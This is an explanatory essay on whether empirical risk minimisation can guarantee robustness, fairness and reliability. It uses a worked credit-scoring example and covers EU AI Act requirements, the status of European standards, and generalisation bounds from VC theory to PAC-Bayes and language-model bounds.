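# Can empirical risk minimisation guarantee robustness, fairness and reliability?

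## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what would count as a guarantee?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way of training a machine-learning model, and *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) describes it as the cornerstone of modern machine learning. An engineer gathers examples, chooses a set of candidate models, and has a computer search for the candidate with the lowest average error on those examples. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind ERM, began in Russia in the 1960s (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). One of its founding questions was which performance guarantees anyone can give for the model this search finds.

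People now ask more of trained models than a low average error. The European Union's key requirements for trustworthy AI include robustness, privacy and fairness. In *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, Pfau and Jung (2024) try to turn each requirement into a choice about how to set up ERM. How far this can work depends on what ERM computes and what counts as a guarantee.

### The parts of the method

A bank may want to predict which loan applicants will repay. The information it has about an applicant, such as income or existing debt, makes up the features $x$. Whether the applicant repays is the label $y$. A model is a function $h$ that turns features into a prediction $h(x)$. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the bank can choose from, such as all settings of one neural network's weights.

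A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each error. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Squared loss is $(y-h(x))^2$. For models that output probabilities, a common choice is log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened.

The bank cares about applicants who have not walked in yet. Write $D$ for the distribution from which applicants come. The risk of a model is its average loss over that whole distribution:

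$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows $D$. The bank does have records of $n$ past borrowers, and on those it can compute the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

ERM selects the model $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest $\hat R$. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats all of supervised deep learning (deep learning from labelled examples) as ERM, with a set of neural networks as $\mathcal{H}$.

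Even the best model usually has some risk. Two applicants with identical features can behave differently, and any model that gives both the same prediction is wrong about one of them. So theorists mostly work with excess risk, the difference between a model's risk and the best achievable risk. Some define the best achievable risk as the lowest over all functions, others as the lowest over functions in $\mathcal{H}$, and the two values can differ substantially.

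### A credit-scoring model, worked by hand

Suppose the bank has eight past borrowers and uses one feature, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments. The borrowers fall into two groups, A and B, which could be two age bands. The model does not use the group.

| Borrower | Debt share | Group | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | A | yes |
| 2 | 14% | A | yes |
| 3 | 26% | A | yes |
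| 4 | 33% | A | no |
| 5 | 37% | A | no |
| 6 | 44% | B | yes |
| 7 | 47% | A | no |
| 8 | 56% | B | no |

Each of the five rules in the hypothesis class predicts repayment if the debt share is below its threshold of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. With zero-one loss, training means counting each rule's errors on the training data and choosing the rule with the fewest.

| Cut-off | Wrong about borrowers | Empirical risk | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
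|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2, 3, 6 | 0.375 | 2/6 | 1/2 |
| 20% | 3, 6 | 0.25 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.125 | 0/6 | 1/2 |
| 40% | 4, 5, 6 | 0.375 | 2/6 | 1/2 |
| 50% | 4, 5, 7 | 0.375 | 3/6 | 0/2 |

ERM picks the cut-off of 30 per cent. A neural network has far too many settings to try one by one, so the computer uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step in whatever direction lowers the same quantity, $\hat R$.

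The bank may prefer a model that outputs probabilities. Suppose the model assigns one repayment probability to everyone under the 30 per cent cut-off and another to everyone over it, and both are chosen to minimise squared loss. Five borrowers lie above the cut-off, and one of them repaid. If the model gives them a repayment probability $p$, the total loss over those five is $(1-p)^2 + 4p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.2$, the share who repaid. Below the cut-off all three repaid, so the best probability there is 1.0. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, set out the general result for physicists, which is that the predictor with the lowest squared-loss risk is the average label among cases with the same features. The 1.0 is a little worrying because it rests on three people, and under log loss a single future default in that bracket would make the loss infinite.

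### Independent draws from one distribution

Generalising from eight borrowers to the next thousand requires assuming that past and future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Under this assumption, the empirical risk of a model that the bank fixed in advance equals the true risk on average, and approaches it as $n$ grows. If the bank chose the model because it did well on the sample, estimating its true risk is harder and requires either a bound that covers the whole hypothesis class or a fresh set of data. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that we keep a separate test set because a network trained on all the data could memorise it.

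Von Luxburg and Schölkopf regard independence as a rather strong assumption. They give handwritten digits from many different writers as an example that comes close to an independent sample, and drug discovery as one that does not. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists test only compounds they have carefully selected, and the results are not a random sample of compounds.

Credit data look more like the drug case. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its repayment records leave out everyone it turned down. The assumption can also fail over time. Pfau and Jung think that in many applications it is realistic only for training data from a short enough period. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes in a footnote that independence typically fails in practice. The theorems are sound, but they depend on an assumption that the people who teach them doubt.

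### Plain and extended ERM

Whether ERM can guarantee fairness, for example, depends partly on what "ERM" covers. Plain ERM uses the formula above, an ordinary average of an ordinary loss. In the example, it selects a rule that is right about everyone in group A and wrong about half of group B, and the formula does not measure this difference. Extended ERM changes the loss, adds constraints or minimises a worst case, but still uses sample averages.

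*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* describes the traditional extension as minimising a weighted sum, $\hat R(h) + \alpha P(h)$, where $P$ measures something unwanted and the engineer finds the weight $\alpha$ by trial and error or some rule of thumb. Let $P$ be the gap between the two groups' error rates and set $\alpha = 1$. The 30 per cent cut-off now scores 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625, while the cut-offs of 10 and 40 per cent tie for best at 0.375 + 0.167 = 0.542. Either of these shrinks the gap from one half to one sixth, but only by making more mistakes about group A. Group B's error rate is still one half.

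*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) separates objectives, which training should optimise, from requirements, which are constraints the model must satisfy. A gain on one requirement therefore cannot make up for a violation of another. Suppose the bank requires an error rate of at most 25 per cent in each group. None of the five cut-offs in the table meets this requirement, because each gives at least one group an error rate of 50 per cent. Minimising the worse group's error rate does not help either, because all five cut-offs tie. The problem is the hypothesis class, since a rule outside it, with a cut-off of 30 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, is right about all eight borrowers. But that rule has to use the applicant's group, which a lender may not be free to do.

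Extended ERM can therefore build a requirement into training, provided that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a model that meets it, but training checks the requirement only on the sample. Many different criteria can be built in this way. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, treat the average as one property of the loss distribution, alongside the median, the variance or the size of the worst tail, and see little reason beyond convenience and precedent to always prefer the average.

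### Language models

Pretraining a language model is close to plain ERM on a very large scale. The features are the text so far, the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the empirical risk is the average log loss per token. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical value of around 2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the true next tokens is about one in seven.

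Neighbouring tokens are not independent draws. One solution is to count each chunk of text the length of the model's context window as a single example. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) defends this as a reasonable model of how some pretraining pipelines load data, but grants that internet text does not arise that way. Another solution is to count each document as an example, but examples are then scarce. Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

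Later stages fit less well. Fine-tuning on example answers is still next-token prediction, but reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises something else, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) writes as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, the model $\pi_\theta$ generates its own answer $y$, a reward $r$ scores the answer, and the second term keeps the model close to a reference version. Every change to the weights $\theta$ changes the distribution of answers the model is trained on, so only the prompts come from a fixed $D$. The reward is usually also a model, fitted to human preferences by minimising log loss. That fitting is itself ERM, and its errors carry over into the training of $\pi_\theta$.

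### Five kinds of claim

A guarantee is a statement that a property holds, together with its assumptions, its threshold and, if it is statistical, its confidence level. The most familiar kind concerns *an average over one distribution*. For the bank: "If future applicants come from the same distribution as past ones, this rule is wrong about at most 20 per cent of them, with 95 per cent confidence." The 20 per cent is the threshold. Theorists usually set the threshold relative to the best model in the class, as in this condition from Holland and Tanabe:

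$$\mathbb{P}\left\{R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h) + \varepsilon\right\} \ge 1-\delta$$

Models that meet such a condition are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence level, $1-\delta$, and "approximately" refers to the tolerance, $\varepsilon$.

The confidence level applies to the bank's draw of a sample, not to any particular applicant. If a hundred banks each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure, about 95 or more would end up with a true statement, and the rest would have a false one with no way of knowing it. Eight borrowers are too few to support a useful statement of this kind. A rule that is wrong about 30 per cent of all applicants still makes at most one mistake on eight of them about a quarter of the time ($0.7^8 + 8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^7 \approx 0.26$), even before accounting for the bank having picked the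 best of five rules. A good long-run average also offers little assurance to someone who uses the model only a few times. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argues that for a diagnostic model used on a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average.

A stricter claim is about the average within every group, such as "The rule is wrong about at most 20 per cent of applicants in A, and at most 20 per cent in B." Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, define a separate risk for each group $g$, $R_g(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y) \mid x \in g]$, and bound the excess risk in all groups at once. A group with share $P(g)$ of the population supplies only about $nP(g)$ of the $n$ examples, and in the general case the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nP(g)}$. For a group that makes up a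 twentieth of the population, the bound is therefore about 4.5 times as large as for the whole population. Their result uses a purpose-built procedure that blends many predictors, because the best rule for one group can be a poor rule for another, as with the cut-offs of 30 and 50 per cent here.

A claim about *every input in a set* involves no averages. An example is "For every applicant with a debt share under 29 per cent, overstating it by up to one percentage point leaves the prediction unchanged." Anyone can verify this for the 30 per cent cut-off by looking at the rule. Verifying it takes no data, and the claim has no confidence level. A low risk does not imply such a claim because, as *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) observes, risk minimisation treats two models as interchangeable if they agree on points from the distribution, even if they differ elsewhere. Boero and colleagues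 train with a requirement on each data point, for example that changing an applicant's gender should barely change a credit prediction. But their definition of successful learning from samples lets the model break the requirement on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, so it is weaker than a proof about every input.

Another kind of guarantee concerns *performance under a distribution not yet seen*, such as "The error rate will stay below 30 per cent in a recession." Whoever makes this guarantee has to specify which recessions it covers. Varshney labels the unknown conditions $\theta$ and suggests minimising $\max_\theta\,(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta))$, where $R^*(\theta)$ is the risk the bank could have achieved had it known $\theta$. The result covers only the values of $\theta$ considered, so the bank has no guarantee in a recession of a kind that nobody included.

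The remaining kind concerns *a property of the training procedure itself*, whichever model it produces: "Adding or removing any one borrower's record barely changes the probability of ending up with any given model." This is the idea behind differential privacy, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Plain ERM lacks this property, as the eight borrowers show. Without borrower 3, the cut-offs of 20 and 30 per cent tie at one mistake each. If the bank breaks ties by choosing the lower cut-off, it publishes 20 per cent without borrower 3 and 30 per cent with them. Anyone who knew the other seven records could then tell from the published rule whether borrower 3 was in the data.

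## What do laws and standards require of a trained model?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act would treat the bank's scoring model as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, along with uses in hiring, education and law enforcement. AI in a product such as an MRI scanner can also be high-risk if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

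The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The preamble gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a bank that launches its model in November 2027 could use the same design for years without having to meet these duties.

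### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently over their lifecycle. "Accuracy" is broader here than in machine learning, where it means the share of predictions that are correct. The European Commission has explained that in Article 15 it means a system's capability to perform the task it was built for (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026).

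On robustness, the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning in use also need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later training data. The bank could easily create such a loop because its records leave out everyone it turned down. If its model refuses most of group B, the next round of training will include no evidence that those refusals were wrong.

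Article 15(5) covers attacks, including data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). Machine-learning researchers usually discuss adversarial examples under robustness, but the Act puts them under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, aim to bridge this kind of gap between legal terms and research. The label matters in practice because, under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions there counts as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but still has to meet the robustness part separately.

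### Article 10: data and bias

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must suit the groups of people the system will be used on. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

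Much of this concerns what goes into ERM, but good inputs do not ensure a fair result. Two of the bank's eight borrowers belong to group B. If B makes up a quarter of all applicants, the sample represents the groups in proportion, yet ERM still picks a rule that misclassifies half of B. Article 10 requires the bank to address such biases, but it does not specify a fairness measure or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

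A provider can compare error rates by ethnicity or religion only if it knows the ethnicity or religion of the people in its data, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The amendment moved the Act's exception for this purpose into a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, but they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

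### The expert group's requirements and NIST's definitions

The Act builds on the work of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out the key requirements that Pfau and Jung start from. There are seven:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
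- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines are not binding. The Act repeats the list in its preamble, and turns parts of it into duties for high-risk systems.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances.

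The definition of reliability calls for a duration and a set of conditions, so it is fairly easy to turn into a test once someone has decided what counts as a failure. Counting every wrong decision would be impractical for most models. A model with a 5 per cent error rate would make a hundred independent decisions without a mistake only 0.6 per cent of the time ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$). The bank might instead define a failure as a month in which the error rate exceeds 15 per cent.

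Robustness is harder to define. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that an international technical report on neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, defines it as maintaining performance under *any* circumstances. No model could meet that definition, since some circumstances destroy the information a prediction depends on. NIST's definition refers instead to "a variety" of circumstances, which is achievable but does not specify which circumstances count.

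### Where the European standards stand

The Act relies on harmonised standards to supply technical detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then cites the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may instead show compliance in another way, and it remains responsible for meeting the law in either case.

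The first standard to get through this process is EN 18286, on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the draft had failed to win enough support from national members and had attracted 1,288 comments. A revised version came out in July, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, so following it does not establish that any particular model is accurate.

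The standard on accuracy and robustness is further behind, and its number has caused confusion. In February 2026 ETUC described a draft called prEN 18229 in two parts, the first on logging, transparency and human oversight and the second on accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as three separate parts. The German standards institute's project page for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has "Accuracy and robustness" as its title, but its abstract describes a document about transparency. DIN opened a Part 4 on accuracy on 4 August 2026, and DIN opened a Part 5 on robustness the same day. The title of Part 2 is therefore almost certainly a leftover, and the series now looks like this:

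| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | DIN lists a draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Open for comment from August to October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Opened in August 2026, with no draft listed that month |
| 5 | Robustness | Opened in August 2026, with no draft listed that month |

The old numbering survives in official guidance. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness.

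In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the most delayed drafts. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target. Two projects that opened in August 2026 had little chance of meeting that target. The drafts on bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) were still in development in July, while the cybersecurity draft (prEN 18282) had gone out for comment in May. Outside the EU process, the international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers formal and statistical methods for assessing neural networks.

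### Who chooses the threshold?

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, no maximum gap between groups and no size of disturbance that a model must withstand. Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find it uncertain whether anyone is developing them. However, providers' technical documentation must list and justify the metrics they used and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups.

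In EU product law, legislation generally sets the required result and standards supply the technical detail. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this is harder to do for AI than for lifts or machinery. They note that the legal wording is supposed to be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance when no standard exists, and there is currently none for accuracy. They doubt that standards will settle the matter, because standards bodies tend to avoid contested value judgements, and they expect the eventual standard to focus on procedure.

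They divide the evaluation of accuracy into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Their example is a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is just as accurate.

The bank's rules show the same problem on a smaller scale. The 10 and 50 per cent cut-offs each misclassify three of the eight borrowers, so both are 62.5 per cent accurate. But under the 10 per cent rule the bank turns away three people who would have repaid, and under the 50 per cent rule it lends to three who default. If a default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer, the second rule's mistakes are five times as expensive. An applicant who needs a loan might weigh the errors differently, and the data don't determine whose weights to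 use.

Tamponi and colleagues argue similarly that anyone assessing robustness has to specify what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use. A video filter for children should let very little harmful material through, even if it blocks some harmless videos, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. Resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. For the bank, "robust" could mean that a typing error in someone's income doesn't change the approval decision, or that the error rate stays stable in a recession, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

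There is a good case for leaving numerical thresholds out of the law. A general requirement of 95 per cent accuracy would be trivial to meet in melanoma screening and perhaps impossible in credit, where unforeseeable job losses and illnesses limit any model's accuracy. The consequences of errors also vary, as does the best performance that current technology allows. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general rules must allow for context, and propose adding domain-specific standards, with a shared repository of tests that providers can update.

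This supports different thresholds for different uses, but not letting a provider choose its threshold after seeing the results. Paul and Nandy propose that the provider declare each threshold as an input, justify it and record it alongside the test result. In their framework of 43 automated checks, robustness thresholds come from the provider's documented baseline and a floor based on the state of the art. When tested on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator, the framework reproduced all the findings of a manual expert audit, including three violations that could lead to penalties, with about 75 per cent less audit labour.

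This evidence comes from only two systems, and matching an auditor is evidence that the checks work but doesn't show that the thresholds are high enough. A provider with a poor baseline can still declare a low threshold unless the required minimum prevents it, and someone has to set that minimum. Even so, declaring thresholds in advance would only modestly extend the documentation the Act already requires, and it would give regulators a specific number to dispute.

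### The requirements as measurable conditions

The table below restates the requirements for the bank and matches each to one of the five kinds of claim from the previous section. The numbers are illustrative.

| Requirement | Where it appears | A condition the bank could check | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 15 | The model is wrong about at most 10% of applicants like past ones, with 95% confidence | Average over one distribution |
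| Resilience to errors and faults | Article 15 | The same, with a limit of 12%, when one income figure in twenty is missing at random | Average over one distribution |
| Reliability | NIST | With applicants like past ones, at most one month in a hundred has an error rate above 15% | Average over one distribution |
| Non-discrimination | Article 10, expert group | The model is wrong about at most 12% of applicants in each group | Average within every group |
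| Resistance to adversarial examples | Article 15 | For every applicant with a debt share over 31%, understating it by up to one point does not turn a refusal into an approval | Every input in a set |
| Robustness and consistent performance | Article 15, NIST | The error rate stays below 15% in any recession with unemployment of up to 12% | Performance under a distribution not yet seen |
| Resistance to data poisoning | Article 15 | Altering any ten training records changes at most 1% of decisions | Property of the training procedure |
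| Privacy | Expert group | Adding or removing one borrower's record changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most 2.7 | Property of the training procedure |
| Representative data | Article 10 | Each group's share of the records is within two points of its share of applicants | None: a property of the data |
| Human oversight | Article 14, expert group | A loan officer can overturn any refusal before the letter goes out | **None: not a property of the model** |
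| Transparency | Article 13, expert group | Every organisation using the model receives its error rates and known limits | **Mostly none** |
| Accountability | Expert group | A named manager answers complaints within a month | **None: not a property of the model** |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Expert group | Training and running the model uses less than a set amount of energy | **None: not a property of the model** |

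Each translation leaves something out. Equal error rates are only one definition of fairness, and a regulator might reasonably prefer another. The wording of a requirement also determines what kind of claim has to be established. If the bank demanded correct decisions for *every* pattern of missing income figures, resilience to faults would become a claim about every input in a set, which is much harder to establish than a claim about an average.

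No training objective can meet the requirements in the bold rows. Suppose two banks use the same model, with identical weights. At one, a loan officer reviews each refusal and can overturn it, while at the other, refusal letters go out automatically. Any loss or constraint calculated from the model's predictions is the same at both banks, so minimising the loss cannot favour the bank with oversight. The same reasoning applies to accountability, because the model's predictions do not depend on who answers complaints.

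Training can make oversight easier, for example by producing a model that refers doubtful cases to a person, but that person still needs the time and authority to act. Paul and Nandy describe an advisory agent that retrieves documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, too fast for a human reviewer to follow. At a bank, an engineer could also include loan officers' past corrections in the loss, so that training optimises the joint performance of model and staff, but training can't ensure that the bank keeps those officers.

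Most of what the Act requires for transparency is information that someone has to write for the organisations that use a system. But whether a person can follow how the model reaches a decision depends on the model itself. Anyone can understand a rule with a single cut-off, and the bank ensures this by admitting only such rules to the hypothesis class before training begins.

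## What does a low training loss guarantee by itself?

A low training loss guarantees nothing by itself. A program that memorises the bank's eight records and predicts default for everyone else has a training loss of zero, but it will be wrong about almost every new applicant who would have repaid. A guarantee about future applicants also needs a limit, either on how many models training could choose from or on how complicated the chosen model is.

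### From one model to infinitely many

Suppose the bank fixes a single rule before looking at any data. Its mistakes on $n$ independent applicants behave like $n$ tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such tosses can stray from its expected value:

$$\mathbb{P}\left\{R(h) > \hat R(h) + \varepsilon\right\} \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives $n = \ln(1/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For a margin of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$), the bank needs 600 applicants.

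ERM breaks this argument because it picks the rule that did best on the sample, and that rule may simply have been lucky. The remedy is to make it unlikely that *any* rule in the class was very lucky. If the class contains $|\mathcal{H}|$ rules, the probability that at least one of them misleads the bank by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

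$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Theorists call this uniform convergence because it covers all the rules in the class at once. A two-sided version also shows that ERM's choice is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best rule in the class. This is because the chosen rule did at least as well on the sample as the best rule, and each rule's sample loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its expected loss.

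With five cut-offs, eight borrowers and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is 0.54. The 30 per cent cut-off misclassified 12.5 per cent of the sample, so the bank can guarantee only that it will misclassify at most 66 per cent of applicants. Tossing a coin would misclassify 50 per cent on average. Theorists call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

If the cut-off can be any number, the class is infinite, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is useless. But on $n$ borrowers with different debt shares, these rules produce only $n+1$ different patterns of predictions. The proof compares the real sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so it only requires counting patterns on $2n$ borrowers.

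The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ controls how fast the number of patterns grows. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a single cut-off, $d = 1$: the class can label one borrower either way, but no cut-off predicts default for the less indebted of two borrowers and repayment for the other. With separate cut-offs for groups A and B, $d = 2$. For a linear rule with $k$ features and an intercept, $d = k+1$. If $d$ is finite, the number of patterns eventually grows no faster than $n^d$, instead of $2^n$, and the required sample size is of order

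$$n \sim \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

| Hypothesis class | Examples needed for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 600 |
| Five cut-offs | 922 |
| A million rules | 3,363 |
| VC dimension 100 | about 41,000, times a constant |
| VC dimension one billion | about 400 billion, times the same constant |

The formula leaves the constant unspecified, so the last two rows show only a scale and can't be used as sample sizes. Their ratio, about ten million, does not depend on the constant. A linear credit score with 99 features belongs in the fourth row. The VC dimension of standard neural networks grows at least in proportion to their number of weights, so large language models belong in the last row or beyond it.

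### Why class-wide bounds fail for deep networks

Deep networks often do well on new data with far fewer examples than this. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed that a loose constant cannot fully explain this gap. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, and replaced the labels with random ones. Standard networks still reached zero training error, but they were wrong about 90 per cent of new images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same kind of network also fitted the training data perfectly, but was wrong about fewer than 15 per cent of new images.

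A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size has the same value for random labels as for true ones. It has to allow for a gap of 90 points with random labels, so it allows for the same gap with true ones. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous.

Uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even when it counts only the models that gradient descent actually finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) gave examples of this in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*. In one, a network learns to tell points on an inner sphere from points on a slightly larger outer one, in a thousand dimensions, with low error on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting dataset looks like any other sample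 from the distribution, but the network misclassified every point in it. A uniform bound has to hold for nearly every sample and every model training might produce, including this pairing, so it cannot give a useful guarantee. These are constructed examples, and they do not rule out other kinds of bounds.

### Bounds that depend on the model found

The union bound does not have to treat all models equally. Before seeing the data, an engineer can give each model a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most one, and allow it a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. The total is still at most $\delta$, and the bound becomes

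$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of the loss. A common choice favours models with short descriptions: if a suitable code can describe a model in $L$ bits, its weight is $2^{-L}$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ equals $L \ln 2$. For 50,000 images and a network with 11 million weights stored at 16 bits each, the square root is about 35, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the network could fit into a kilobyte, the square root would be 0.24. Compression can therefore turn a good training score into a guarantee, provided that the compressed model still scores well.

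PAC-Bayes theory extends this bound to a model drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, which training produces. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ plus a small correction replaces the term $\ln(1/P(h))$. The KL term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, the weights chosen in advance. The bound then covers only the *average* risk of models drawn from $Q$, so a single model could have a higher risk.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this approach for networks with many more weights than training examples, trained to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Their best bound on the error rate was about 16 per cent, while the measured rate was around 3 per cent. The bound applied to a network whose weights are random, so the ordinary network they started from still had no guarantee.

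Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an ordinary network without changing it or its training. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound of its own, then count how often the two models disagree on images that were not used to train the network and need no labels. The network's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. For a CIFAR-10 network with a measured error of 5.84 per cent, this gives a bound of 28.13 per cent with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 35.06 per cent with a compressed one, at 99 per cent confidence. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, exceeded $10^{21}$ per cent.

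This is progress, but much of the surrogates' success comes from data splitting. The compressed surrogate was first trained on half of the training images, and its bound came from images outside that half. Bazinet and colleagues report that the further, compressed stage of training brought little or no improvement. An ordinary held-out test also gives a much tighter bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error rate of 5.84 per cent on 10,000 fresh images would put the true rate below 7.4 per cent at the same confidence. A held-out test is therefore better for someone who only wants to know a finished model's error rate. The bounds are more useful for explaining why training works, or when labelled data are too scarce to set aside.

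### What the bounds for language models cover

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They counted each document as one example, so they had to compress the models drastically. The versions of GPT-2 with non-vacuous bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treat tokens as the data points instead. They compare the loss on each token with the loss expected given all the text before it. These differences average out over a long text even when the tokens are dependent, and because the sample is much larger, milder compression is enough.

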